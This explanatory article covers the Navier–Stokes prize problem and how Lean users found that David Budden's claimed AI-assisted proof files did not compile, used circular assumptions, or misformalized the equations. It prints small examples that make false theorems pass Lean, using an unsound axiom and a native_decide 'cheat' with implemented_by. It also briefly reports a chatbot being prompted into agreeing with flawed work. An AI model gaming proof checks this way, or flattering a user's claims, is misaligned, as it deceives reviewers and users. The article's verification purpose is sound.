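# How mathematicians answered David Budden's claimed Navier–Stokes proof

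## What does the Navier–Stokes problem ask, and how can software check an answer?

In December 2025 David Budden, formerly of the AI company Google DeepMind, said that with the help of AI he had, or would soon have, a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem that the proof language Lean could check. Mathematicians and Lean experts examined the fragments he posted and by early January 2026 had found no proof in them. In the Lean community forum thread *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), Jason Rute wrote that Budden seemed never to have had "anything remotely resembling a working Lean proof". Others solved the problem later that year. In September, OpenAI announced a proof of two of the problem's four official versions in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

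### The equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a viscous fluid, such as water or air, moves. At each point x and time t the fluid has a velocity u(x, t), an arrow with three components, and a pressure p(x, t), a single number. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put a question about these equations on its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Charles Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the Institute's official description, starts from two equations for an incompressible fluid. In compact notation they read:

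∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

∇ · u = 0

The first equation is Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration, which has two parts. The term ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point, and (u · ∇)u is the change from the parcel moving to where the flow is different. The right side is the sum of the forces. The term νΔu is friction, which pulls the velocity at each point towards the average around it. The viscosity ν, a positive number, sets the strength of this pull. The term −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure to low. The last term, f, is the forcing, an external push such as gravity or a stirring spoon, and a flow with f = 0 is called unforced. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible, so as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it.

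The pressure has no equation of its own for how it changes over time. Terence Tao (2011), in *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier-Stokes global regularity problem*, recalls the standard derivation, in which taking the divergence of the first equation and using the second gives a formula for Δp in terms of u and f. So the velocity everywhere at one instant determines the pressure at that instant, up to some freedom that will matter below.

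A flow also needs a starting point, the initial velocity u₀(x) = u(x, 0). Fefferman requires u₀ to be smooth, which means that it has derivatives of every order, and divergence-free, so that the fluid is incompressible from the start. In unbounded space he also requires u₀ and all its derivatives to die away faster than any power of the distance. In symbols, for every derivative ∂^α and every K there is a constant C with

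|∂^α u₀(x)| ≤ C (1 + |x|)^(−K).

The force must satisfy the same kind of bound in space and time together. A solution counts as physically reasonable if u and p are smooth at all points and all times t ≥ 0, and if ∫ |u(x, t)|² dx stays below a single constant for all time. This integral is the fluid's kinetic energy, up to a constant factor.

Global regularity means that a flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever. Mathematicians have long known that every smooth initial velocity u₀ has a smooth unforced solution up to some time T that depends on u₀. Fefferman calls the largest possible T the blow-up time. If it is finite, the velocity grows without bound as that time approaches, which is called blow-up. Finite energy does not rule this out, because the fast region can shrink as it speeds up.

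Two easier cases were settled long ago. In two dimensions, smooth flows stay smooth, though Fefferman warns that this gives no hint about three dimensions, because the main difficulties are absent in two. In three dimensions, flows stay smooth if the initial velocity is small enough. In 1934, Jean Leray introduced a weaker notion of solution that does not require the equations to hold at each point. One multiplies the equations by a smooth test function, integrates, and shifts the derivatives onto the test function, so that u need not be differentiable. Leray proved that these weak solutions always exist, but not that they are smooth, which is the question behind the prize problem.

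The Navier–Stokes problem is to prove a theorem about all solutions of the equations, or to exhibit one that breaks down. Press accounts sometimes misleadingly describe this as "solving" the equations. Cook (2026) points out in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that nobody can write down a general formula for the solutions, and that engineers have computed them numerically for decades.

### The four statements

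Fefferman accepts a proof of any one of four statements. There is one statement of regularity and one of breakdown for unbounded space, and one of each for a periodic box, where the flow repeats with period 1 in every direction. The periodicity rules out problems at infinity.

| Statement | Setting | Force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | whole space | zero | every smooth, decaying initial velocity has a smooth solution for all time, with bounded energy |
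| B | periodic box | zero | every smooth, periodic initial velocity has a smooth, periodic solution for all time |
| C | whole space | any smooth, decaying force | for some initial velocity and some force there is no such solution |
| D | periodic box | any smooth, periodic force that decays in time | for some initial velocity and some force there is no such solution |

C is weaker than the denial of A. A is false if some initial velocity has no smooth solution when the force is zero, while C is true if there is no smooth solution for some combination of initial velocity and smooth force. Zero is a smooth force, so C is true whenever A is false. But A and C could both be true, if a fluid can blow up when a particular force stirs it but never when left alone.

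This came up when experts discussed Budden's claim on the forum. On 3 January 2026 Tomas Skrivan was drafting a Lean version of the problem there, and Mirek Olšák asked whether one could easily prove that the breakdown statement is the negation of the regularity statement. Skrivan doubted it, because the positive statement "assumes that the force term f is zero for some reason". Eric Wieser then quoted the reason from Fefferman's text, which offers four alternatives "to give reasonable leeway to solvers". Solvers can prove regularity for the unforced case alone, or use a force to produce breakdown.

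Since C follows whenever A fails, at least one of the two must be true, and proving "A or C" requires no knowledge of fluids. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal versions of the prize problems, includes a checked proof that at least one of the four statements holds. The proof uses only the zero force and a rescaling to handle the viscosity. If u solves the equations with viscosity ν, then u(x, t/ν)/ν solves them with viscosity 1, after a matching change to pressure and force, so a breakdown at one viscosity gives a breakdown at every other. A solver has to prove one specific statement, because a proof of only "regularity or breakdown" establishes nothing about fluids.

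A proof of C can therefore also leave A undecided. OpenAI's proof of C and D in September 2026 used a smooth force. Later, in November, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) noted work by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster on a singularity without a force.

Fefferman's original wording of the periodic problem required the velocity to repeat from one box to the next, but not the pressure. A pressure that rises steadily in one direction acts on the fluid as a uniform push. Tao showed in 2011 that this freedom lets one average away the effect of the force, so regularity with a force and regularity without one become equivalent. Under that wording, D was in effect the exact negation of B. An erratum to the official text now requires the pressure to be periodic too, so D is again weaker than the negation of B, just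 as C is weaker than the negation of A in whole space. A dozen symbols changed the logic of the problem even though specialists had written and read the text, and anyone who translates it into a language for computers runs the same risk at every line.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check them. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 for proving computer code correct, according to the short history in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), and mathematicians took it up later. Here is a complete theorem:

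```lean
theorem toy (a b : Nat) :
    a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, a and b. The second line is the formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean's language. Everything after `:= by` is the proof, which here uses `Nat.add_comm`, a theorem already in Lean's library that natural numbers can be added in either order.

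When someone runs this file, Lean processes it with two programs, the elaborator and the kernel. The elaborator reads the text, fills in what the author left out, carries out instructions such as `exact`, and assembles a fully explicit proof. It is large and has bugs. The kernel then checks the explicit proof against the rules of Lean's logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book about the kernel, describes it as a program with the minimum of machinery for building and checking expressions in that logic. This separation makes the result trustworthy because the kernel must check every proof, whatever errors the elaborator or an AI writing the text makes, and people can examine a small program far more thoroughly than a large one. Programmers have also written independent kernels in other languages, so a sceptic can check the same proof with several.

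Most Lean mathematics builds on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems that ranges from arithmetic to a good deal of modern analysis. Mathlib has the derivatives and integrals needed to state the Navier–Stokes problem, but working on the problem is harder. Skrivan remarked in January 2026 that even the known partial results might require Sobolev spaces, a standard tool for measuring functions by the average size of their derivatives, and that Mathlib did not yet have them.

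A file compiles when it passes Lean's checks without errors. The toy theorem compiles. If its second line is changed to `a + b = a` and the proof is left alone, Lean stops with an error at that line, because `Nat.add_comm` proves a different statement. The new statement is false, for example when b = 1, but there are still ways to make it compile.

```lean
theorem gap (a b : Nat) : a + b = a := by
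  sorry

axiom shortcut (a b : Nat) : a + b = a
theorem borrowed (a b : Nat) : a + b = a := shortcut a b
```

The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, which lets authors outline a long argument and fill in the missing proofs later. An `axiom` is a statement that the file assumes without proof. Lean accepts the axiom `shortcut` without a warning, and `borrowed` follows correctly from it. But `shortcut` is false, because setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives 1 = 0. Any statement can be deduced from that contradiction, including all four of Fefferman's statements and their negations.

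Both devices can be used honestly, as long as the reader can find them. Mathematics in Lean ordinarily rests on three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are known to be consistent. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* recommends adding others to explore an idea before putting effort into a proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For `gap` it reports `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, and for `borrowed` it reports `shortcut`.

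### Three questions for any Lean proof

The Lean community maintains a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, and most of it comes down to three questions.

1. Does it compile?
2. What does it assume?
3. Does its formal statement say what the problem says?

The first question is the easiest to answer, since anyone with a computer can run the file. But Lean and Mathlib change constantly, with little guarantee that old code will run on new versions, so a file may compile on its author's machine and fail on someone else's. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore asks for a whole repository, which records the exact versions. If the file doesn't compile even with those versions, anyone who offers it as the evidence for a theorem has offered none, and a critic can say so without finding the mathematical mistake. The theorem may still be true, and the author may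 still have a proof on paper.

The main check for the second question is the command `#print axioms`. It catches gaps that are easy to miss by eye. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor can mark a main theorem as successful even though a lemma it depends on still contains `sorry`. The command also shows when a proof relies on running compiled code, as `native_decide` does, which requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. An extra axiom doesn't necessarily disqualify a proof. Jason Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, could imagine a serious proof that takes as an axiom some important earlier result too hard to verify in Lean, but he added that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

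Assumptions can also sit in a place where `#print axioms` does not look:

```lean
theorem circular (a b : Nat) (h : a + b = a) :
    a + b = a := h
```

This theorem compiles, contains no `sorry` and uses no axiom. But it proves only that a + b = a if a + b = a, because the hypothesis `h` is the desired conclusion. This is easy to spot in a three-line theorem, but a file of several thousand lines might assume a harmless-looking estimate on the velocity that already implies the regularity the theorem is supposed to prove.

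No command answers the third question, whether the formal statement is the one the author meant. Lean can certify only that a formal statement has a proof. The community's checklist includes an example in which a Lean definition gives a name to the statement 2 + 2 = 5. The definition compiles, but this doesn't prove the statement. It is just as easy to give the name of a famous conjecture to a formula that means something else. Mathematicians call the result a misformalization, a formal statement that does not match the mathematical problem.

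For Navier–Stokes there is a good deal to get wrong. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a Lean version of the four statements, spells out each of Fefferman's conditions as a separate clause. The decay of the initial velocity, for instance, becomes a bound of the form

`‖iteratedFDeriv ℝ m u₀ x‖ ≤ C / (1 + ‖x‖) ^ K`

where the left side measures the m-th derivative of u₀ at x. Other clauses cover smoothness, incompressibility, the force, bounded energy and, following the erratum, periodic pressure. Some of them do more than a casual reader would suspect. By convention Lean assigns the derivative zero to a function at any point where it has no derivative. A velocity field so jagged that it had no derivative anywhere would thus count as divergence-free, and only the separate demand for smoothness keeps it out.

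The starting time also needs care, because an ordinary time derivative at t = 0 depends on moments just before the start, when the flow is undefined. Google DeepMind's version uses a one-sided derivative there, while *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* imposes the equations only for t > 0. By continuity, the two approaches are equivalent for a flow that is smooth right up to t = 0. According to Skrivan's account of Budden's claims, the formal version Budden was using had faults that kept it from testing the problem at all.

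A theorem can be true and fully checked without being the one the prize requires. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* is a formal proof that weak solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations exist, both on the periodic box and in whole space. It compiles, and `#print axioms` returns only the three standard axioms. Its documentation states that the repository does not claim that the solutions are smooth or unique, though a newcomer who saw "Navier–Stokes", "existence" and "machine-checked" together might think the prize had been won. The proof formalizes a kind of result that Leray proved on paper in 1934.

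Software can help with part of this. Comparator, a tool for judging submissions that may be misleading, starts from a challenge file in which a trusted person has written the formal statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. It then checks that the submitted theorem matches that statement exactly, including every definition it uses, that the kernel accepts the proof, and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Comparator prevents a submitter from quietly altering the theorem, but a person still has to write the challenge file and read Fefferman's conditions correctly.

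## What did Budden claim, and what did he make public?

Between about 20 December 2025 and 5 January 2026, Budden published some mathematics, a few Lean files and a screenshot, and he promised more. He never published a finished proof that anyone could have run through a tool like Comparator. Nearly all of what he published was on X (formerly Twitter), and other sites preserve very little of it in his own words. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who read his posts at the time.

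The fullest account is the forum thread that Freeman opened on 2 January, about two weeks after the claim, to ask where Lean users were discussing it. Eric Wieser answered that most of the discussion was on Twitter and that the forum had nothing to discuss yet without "the promised Lean file". Some later participants had read Budden's files or tried to run them. Their posts are good evidence of what the files contained, but weaker evidence of exactly what he said about them.

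### Budden's background

Budden worked in engineering at DeepMind. *Using JAX to accelerate our research* (Budden and Hessel, 2020) explains why the company's researchers adopted JAX, a machine learning framework from Google Research. It describes the engineers' job as building tools, scaling up algorithms and creating virtual and physical worlds for training and testing AI systems. In slides written with Hessel, Budden presented DeepMind's JAX "ecosystem" and asked how the company could keep supporting its researchers' work with the framework.

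The evidence for his later career is thinner. In a machine-made video transcript on the site Learning Library, a commentator calls him a former director of engineering at Google DeepMind and the founder and chief executive of a company called "Pingu". The transcript spells Budden's surname at least three ways, so the company's name may be wrong too. Mirek Olšák called the company a new startup, and on 2 January he reported a "common belief" that Budden was making bold claims to draw attention to it. Nobody in the thread quotes Budden on his reasons.

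Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, recalled that the DeepMind connection lent Budden some extra credence "at the very beginning of the saga", because people knew that researchers at DeepMind were thinking about Navier–Stokes. Wieser pointed out that Budden was not an author of DeepMind's related paper on unstable singularities, blow-ups that need very finely tuned starting conditions. None of these sources links Budden to DeepMind's research on fluids.

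### The claim

Budden made his claim public on or around the weekend of 20 December 2025, when, according to Learning Library's transcript, he published equations produced with ChatGPT 5.2, together with what he called a "lean proof". By 21 December people were trading on the result in *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* (2025), a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold. These dates fit Buzzard's recollection that Budden posted Lean code on "day 1".

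The commentator in the video adds that Budden promised to publish a full proof. The transcript gives the deadline as "December first", but Budden made the promise three weeks after that date. The commentator may well have said "December 31st", the last day Budden could meet the terms of his bet. Budden also shared some of his prompts to the AI. The commentator, who claimed no mathematical expertise, said that Budden had asked the model to check his work in a way that encouraged it to agree with him.

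It is unclear which of Fefferman's four statements Budden meant to prove, because no source records him naming A, B, C or D. Freeman described the claim as a Lean proof that the equation is "well behaved". Read literally, that means global regularity, so statement A or B. The bet was only about a solution to the problem, so a proof of breakdown would have counted too. Tomas Skrivan reported that Budden said he was using a formal version from a group called LeanDojo. The main statement in that version joined regularity and breakdown with an "or", so using it doesn't show which answer he expected.

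A proof of regularity has to cover every possible smooth flow, usually with an estimate that stops the velocity from growing without bound, while a single example is enough to prove breakdown. Without knowing which result Budden was trying to prove, a reader can't tell what the missing part of his argument needed to contain.

It is also unclear how much Budden said he already had. Freeman understood him to be claiming a Lean proof. According to the video, Budden called his first posting a proof and promised the full version later. Jason Rute, who had followed the releases, read the public claims as "ambitious promises to deliver". He did not think Budden had a working proof, partly because Budden had talked about writing all the code at the last minute. Rute inferred this from remarks he paraphrases, but it fits the terms of the bet, in which Budden undertook to produce a solution and did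 not say he had one. The cautious reading is that Budden said he had some mathematics and a first Lean file that he called a proof, and promised a complete proof later.

### The bets

Budden had also bet money on the promise. According to the Manifold page, a correct proof would win him his bet with Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, and Isaac King, an active user of prediction markets, but the page does not give the stakes or the terms. Posters in Freeman's thread discuss "the $10,000 bet" without naming the other party, and the video gives the same sum. Wieser wrote that engaging with Budden at the right time might bring in $10,000, "or at least a $1k charity donation". There may have been two bets with different stakes, but Wieser did not explain the smaller figure.

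The mathematician Timothy Chow copied the central clause of the $10,000 bet into the thread. Budden bet that he would "upload a paper to arXiv.org during the calendar year 2025", and that the paper would solve the Navier–Stokes problem. ArXiv is the public archive where mathematicians post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Olšák gave a second condition, that the Clay Mathematics Institute recognise the paper as a solution. Budden could therefore lose the bet on 31 December if he had uploaded nothing, but he could not win it until the Institute recognised his paper.

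Chow wasn't sure whether a paper would count as "uploaded" under the bet if arXiv's moderators rejected it. He had known papers to wait for weeks or be rejected for no obvious reason, and an author new to a field may also need an established one to endorse the submission. He saw no problem if Budden submitted his paper in December and it appeared in January. Olšák thought even a rejected paper could count. He read the clause as requiring only that Budden submit a paper, so Budden might still win after a rejection, provided he published the same proof elsewhere and the Institute accepted it. Chow replied that the bet did not use the word "submit", and that one could reasonably say a paper missing from arXiv had never been uploaded there.

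The disagreement would have mattered only if Budden had submitted a paper to arXiv in 2025, and no one reports that he did. On 3 January Buzzard asked the others to stop debating "a non-existing arxiv paper", and nobody corrected him. If he was right, Budden missed the deadline under either reading and lost the bet. It is unknown whether he paid. The surviving copy of the Manifold page dates from before the deadline, and forum posters were still discussing the bet as though it were open in the first days of January.

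### The files

On 3 January Rute listed what he had seen of Budden's Lean work: two files Budden had posted on separate occasions, a third Budden had shared privately with the mathematician Elliot Glazer, and at least one screenshot. The Manifold page gives one filename, `ns-lite.lean`.

| Release | Date | Access | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Lean file | about 20 December 2025 | public | did not compile |
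| `ns-lite.lean` | by 23 December | public | judged invalid; probably the same as the first file |
| File sent to Glazer | before 3 January 2026 | private, though Budden posted that he had shared it | no public copy known |
| Later Lean file | by 2 January | public | compiled, with partial results |
| Screenshot | by 3 January | public | showed errors still to fix |

The table lists three public files, but Rute counted two, so two of the rows probably describe the same file. The most likely pair is the first file and `ns-lite.lean`. On the Manifold page, Glazer argued that critics tend to stop reading a proof once they find an extra axiom in it, citing `ns-lite.lean` as an example. Rute remembered someone on X worrying about Budden's first code using `native_decide`, which adds such an axiom. This evidence isn't conclusive, and nobody in either discussion says outright that the two files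 are the same. The date of 23 December comes from a ruling the market's creator posted that day in reply to Glazer's comment.

The order of the middle items is also uncertain, because Rute did not say whether Glazer received his file before or after Budden posted the one that compiled. Rute said that Glazer had been coaching Budden, and that Budden seemed to have learned to use Lean correctly as a result. Budden went from a file that didn't compile to one that did within two weeks, which supports this to some extent.

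Budden does not seem to have presented that file as a solution. Olšák wrote that "even Budden says these are just some basic results", and added that he didn't know enough about differential equations to judge how hard or meaningful it was to put those results into Lean. Rute called the file quite incomplete. So Budden, by Olšák's account, and his critics agreed that the only file of his known to compile did not prove the theorem. He later posted the screenshot, with many errors he was still trying to fix. On 3 January Rute described this as "the last we heard of him".

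### His account of the delay

Two days later Wieser pasted a post by Budden into the thread, the only passage of Budden's own words that the forum preserves. Budden swore at Lean and wrote "I endeavour to finalise this" and "I'm fighting an uphill battle with mathlib, not with LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). Five days after the end of 2025, he was still promising a finished proof, and he blamed mathlib, Lean's library, for the delay.

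According to Rute, one of Budden's main complaints was that code that worked on his own computer failed in Lean's web editor, although both ran versions of Lean 4. His surprise is understandable, since under a common convention, versions with the same first number are supposed to be compatible. As Wieser understood it, Lean does not explicitly claim to follow that convention. Wieser was unsure at first whether Budden had the same version in both places. He concluded from Budden's errors, which came from a change to a part of Mathlib named `WithLp`, that the versions were different.

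That change affects almost any file about fluids. In Mathlib, the usual type for a velocity in three-dimensional space is `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3)`. It consists of three real numbers inside a wrapper, `WithLp`, which tells Lean to measure length in the ordinary way, as the square root of the sum of the squares. Without the wrapper, Mathlib takes the largest of the three components as the length. Older versions let an author supply three bare numbers where Lean expected the wrapped kind, and newer ones do not. A small illustration, which does not come from Budden's files:

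```lean
-- accepted only by older versions of Mathlib
example (v : Fin 3 → ℝ) : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3) := v

-- accepted since the change
example (v : Fin 3 → ℝ) : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3) :=
  WithLp.toLp 2 v
```

The mathematics in the two examples is the same. A long file written in the older style could produce many errors in the web editor without containing any mathematical mistakes, so Budden was describing a real nuisance. Olšák agreed that Lean was far less convenient for differential equations than computer algebra systems, but he would have expected an AI able to solve a Millennium problem to cope with that too.

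However, Budden could have avoided the version problem by posting a whole repository, as the Lean community's checklist asks, instead of single files, so it cannot explain why no proof appeared. Rute wrote that full projects "would have helped a lot", and that Budden was never open about how he had installed Lean or which version he had. Glazer had been urging him to make his code work in the web editor so that others could easily check it. Rute also doubted that anyone would now help Budden with the problem, given his behaviour.

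Wieser then proposed in the thread that Lean's editor show people which version of Mathlib they are using. On 12 January the developer Marc Huisinga replied that this would not have prevented "the Budden situation", which is the thread's last mention of Budden. The thread ended the same day, and a copy from 28 February 2026 contains no link to a completed proof.

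## What was wrong with the Lean files he posted?

Readers found faults in nearly everything Budden posted, some far more serious than others. One can be fixed in three lines, while another means that a file has nothing to do with three-dimensional fluids. The forum thread that Freeman opened quotes one line of Budden's Lean, and the Manifold page quotes one type. The other faults are known only from descriptions by people who had read the files.

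### The first file did not compile

Mirek Olšák wrote in the thread that the first file puzzled him. It had so many errors that he suspected no one had tried to run Lean on it, and he imagined someone had asked a chatbot to translate a mathematical document. Kevin Buzzard considered the affair "all over on day 1", when the code Budden offered as evidence that he was onto something did not compile.

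Lean doesn't stop at the first error, which makes such a file harder to judge than one might expect. When a proof fails, Lean reports the error, puts the axiom behind `sorry` in place of the missing proof, and carries on. A small invented example:

```lean
theorem broken (a b : Nat) : a + b = a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b     -- error here

theorem later (a : Nat) : a + 1 = a :=
  broken a 1                 -- no error here
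```

The second theorem is false, but Lean reports no error in it because it follows correctly from the first. The error count is therefore a poor measure of how much of an argument is missing. One error can leave every later theorem unproved, and a single change of notation in Mathlib can cause fifty errors.

A Lean file that doesn't compile isn't evidence of a proof. Olšák's suspicion could explain the errors, but so could a problem with Mathlib versions, which Budden had trouble with later. The best reason to think that the first file had never worked is the only line of it quoted in the thread, a numerical inequality that Lean would reject with any version of Mathlib from that time.

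### Circular logic and assumed mathematics

Jason Rute described the early files as "very circular in their logic", with lots of axioms and assumptions. He gave no examples, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce. Since the velocity grows without bound before a blow-up, a flow whose top speed stays below some limit up to every finite time never breaks down. The hard question is whether such a limit exists. An author who assumes that it does can finish in one line:

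```lean
import Mathlib

axiom Flow : Type
axiom SmoothForever : Flow → Prop
axiom topSpeed : Flow → ℝ → ℝ

-- a known theorem
axiom continuation (u : Flow) :
    (∀ T : ℝ, ∃ M : ℝ, ∀ t < T, topSpeed u t ≤ M) →
    SmoothForever u

-- what the prize asks for
axiom speed_bound (u : Flow) :
    ∀ T : ℝ, ∃ M : ℝ, ∀ t < T, topSpeed u t ≤ M

theorem regularity (u : Flow) : SmoothForever u :=
  continuation u (speed_bound u)
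```

This invented file compiles, and its last line is a valid deduction. With enough work someone could replace the axiom `continuation` with a proof, but `speed_bound` restates global regularity. The command `#print axioms regularity` lists both axioms, but a reader has to know some fluid mechanics to see which one is the problem.

An author can also put the same assumption in a definition. Suppose the author defines a `Flow` as a velocity field with a limit on its speed. Then `speed_bound` no longer appears in the list of axioms, and the proof is as short as before. But the theorem now covers only flows with such a limit, and the author has not shown that every initial velocity produces such a flow. Rute mentioned assumptions as well as axioms, so Budden's files may have contained both forms.

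Anyone who wrote about fluids in Lean in 2025 had to build much of the background mathematics or assume it. In February, Zheng (2025), in *Formalizing some fluid PDE theory*, asked whether the Lean community was interested in the basic theory of the Euler equation, which describes a fluid without viscosity. Terence Tao replied that, as he understood it, Lean did not yet have even the Sobolev embedding theorem, so he would call the project "premature". That theorem bounds a function's largest value using the average size of its derivatives, and work on fluids uses it constantly. Zheng thought the project could start with another way of measuring smoothness, and remembered seeing a related inequality in Mathlib.

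So an honest author might well have taken the embedding theorem as a clearly labelled axiom and proved something that depended on it. That gap could be filled later, and *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* shows that a substantial theorem about these equations can be proved without extra axioms. A circular proof can't be repaired in this way, because a proof that starts from `speed_bound` has nothing left once `speed_bound` is removed. Neither discussion lists Budden's axioms, so the judgment that his early files were beyond repair rests on Rute's description of them as "circular".

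### A true inequality and the wrong command

The line that Olšák quoted was "allegedly" in Budden's code:

```lean
have h_exp : Real.exp (-2) < 0.14 := by native_decide
```

The word `have` introduces an intermediate fact inside a longer proof. The fact here is true, since exp(−2), or 1/e², is about 0.1353. Olšák objected that `native_decide` cannot prove a statement of this kind. He said he was not objecting to its presence.

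The command looks for a decision procedure, a program that returns true or false for the statement, then compiles and runs it. If the result is true, Lean uses an axiom to accept the statement in the proof. This works well for whole numbers, where a program can calculate both sides and compare them.

Mathlib has no procedure that Lean can run to compare two real numbers. Mathlib's *Real numbers from Cauchy sequences* defines a real number as a class of sequences of fractions. The terms of each sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, and two sequences represent the same number if the gap between them shrinks to zero. A program that reads the first million terms of a sequence can't determine which number it represents, because the later terms may settle somewhere else. Mathlib contains a formal decision procedure for comparing two real numbers, but it comes from `Classical.choice`, an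 axiom that supplies an answer without any means of computing it.

In January 2026, a thread started by Cookie Guy (2026), *Making Reals computable (sometimes) using coercion*, turned to a similar example, 23 < e^π. Aaron Liu pointed out that such comparisons are not decidable, and Stepan Nesterov replied that one can still compute both sides to a certain precision and prove the inequality. Both were right, because good enough approximations eventually separate two different numbers, but a program that keeps improving its approximations never stops if the numbers are equal, so no single procedure can handle every pair. For exp(−2) and 0.14, three decimal places are enough.

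Meiburg (2025), in *Discussion*, answered questions about ComputableReal, an add-on package that attaches computable upper and lower bounds to many real numbers so that `native_decide` has something to run. With the package, `native_decide` could prove that √2 is greater than 4/3. When Bolton Bailey tried an expression containing 2^(−1/4), a kind of power the package did not support, he got an error that part of the definition "does not have executable code". Budden's line should fail in much the same way with ordinary Mathlib. Olšák allowed for an exception if one were to "refactor real numbers", and the line might have worked with ComputableReal, but nobody reports that Budden used any such package.

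Snir Broshi then posted a short proof that works with Mathlib alone. The comments here are additions:

```lean
import Mathlib

example : Real.exp (-2) < 0.14 := by
  -- write -2 as 2 * (-1), then exp (n * x) as (exp x) ^ n
  rw [show (-2 : ℝ) = (2 : ℕ) * -1 by norm_num, Real.exp_nat_mul]
  -- now to prove: exp (-1) ^ 2 < 0.14
  grw [Real.exp_neg_one_lt_d9]
  -- now to prove: 0.3678794412 ^ 2 < 0.14
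  norm_num
```

In ordinary notation the argument is

exp(−2) = exp(−1)² < 0.3678794412² ≈ 0.13534 < 0.14.

The command `rw` rewrites the left side as a square. Then `grw` replaces exp(−1) with a slightly larger number, which is allowed because exp(−1) is positive and squaring preserves the order of positive numbers. The larger number comes from Mathlib's *Bounds on specific values of the exponential*, a file of proved estimates. Finally, `norm_num`, Mathlib's arithmetic tool, proves the remaining comparison of two decimals in steps that the kernel can check.

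The fault is minor, and someone who knows Mathlib could fix it in minutes. But the line supports Olšák's suspicion about the first file, since an author who ran the file would have seen an error there.

### How much does `native_decide` matter?

Rute and Elliot Glazer also disagreed about `native_decide` on 3 January. Rute thought the alarm on X over its use in Budden's first code was an overreaction. He considered the command inconsistent in theory but said it has practical uses and sometimes works as a first step. He added that Budden's code didn't compile at that point anyway. Glazer answered that anyone who claims a Lean proof of a very famous conjecture has "a massive onus" to meet the highest standards. He called the command a yellow flag, not a red one, and thought it fair to criticise its use here.

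The theoretical problem is that Lean lets a programmer attach a replacement program to a definition, usually to make it run faster. The kernel reasons about the definition, while `native_decide` runs the replacement. If the two differ, the command can prove something false:

```lean
def replacement : Nat := 1

@[implemented_by replacement]
def original : Nat := 0

theorem cheat : original = 1 := by native_decide
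```

`original` is defined as 0, but the compiled program uses 1, so the comparison evaluates to true. The Lean Language Reference warns that anyone who uses a library has to trust every such replacement in it.

Few people who use `native_decide` are trying to cheat. On 21 December 2025, just after Budden's claim, GasStationManager noted in *Automated verification of native_decide* (2025) that several AI systems were known to produce proofs that use the command, and that most of these uses were harmless. Buzzard compared the command there to Python, which people trust for calculations although nobody has formally verified it. Kim Morrison pointed out that Mathlib does not allow the command. GasStationManager proposed to count a use of it as verified once someone finds a proof of the same statement without it. Broshi's three lines do this for the inequality in Budden's code, though that wasn't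 why he posted them.

Rute had the better argument about this file. A command that fails adds no axiom, so nobody had to trust the compiler. Glazer's standard starts to matter once there is a complete proof. With the Lean versions of the time, outside checkers could not check a proof that used `native_decide`, because they had no access to Lean's compiler. One such line in a finished proof of a Millennium problem would have prevented reviewers from checking it with independent kernels, even though someone could usually have proved the calculation in the ordinary way.

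A change to Lean in February 2026 made the command easier to audit. Before then, every use appeared in the output of `#print axioms` under the same general names, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each computation would get its own axiom, and that a reader could click the axiom's name to jump to the command that added it. Reviewers can now see which calculation they are being asked to trust.

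### Functions on a line

A commenter on the Manifold page reported a more serious fault in `ns-lite.lean`. Glazer had remarked there that, as far as he could tell, no one had checked the file's formal statement. The commenter then looked at what seemed to be the right file and found its definition of a solution, `NSSolution`, "pretty clearly incorrect". The physical quantities in it were functions from ℝ to ℝ, with no three-dimensional space.

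In Lean the type of a function fixes what goes in and what comes out. These two invented definitions show the difference:

```lean
structure LineFlow where
  velocity : ℝ → ℝ

structure SpaceFlow where
  velocity : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3) → ℝ →
             EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3)
```

The velocity in `LineFlow` takes one number and returns one number. In `SpaceFlow`, it takes a position with three coordinates and a time, and returns three components. Google DeepMind's Lean version of Fefferman's statements uses the `SpaceFlow` pattern, `ℝ^n → ℝ → ℝ^n`.

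A function from ℝ to ℝ can take a position or a time as its input, but not both. Even with a second input for time, it could only describe a fluid on a line, where incompressibility means that the velocity is the same at every point. If the velocity also has to die away at large distances, as Fefferman requires of the initial velocity, it must be zero everywhere. The problem is hard because a fluid in three dimensions can turn, stretch and squeeze without changing its volume, and none of this can happen on a line.

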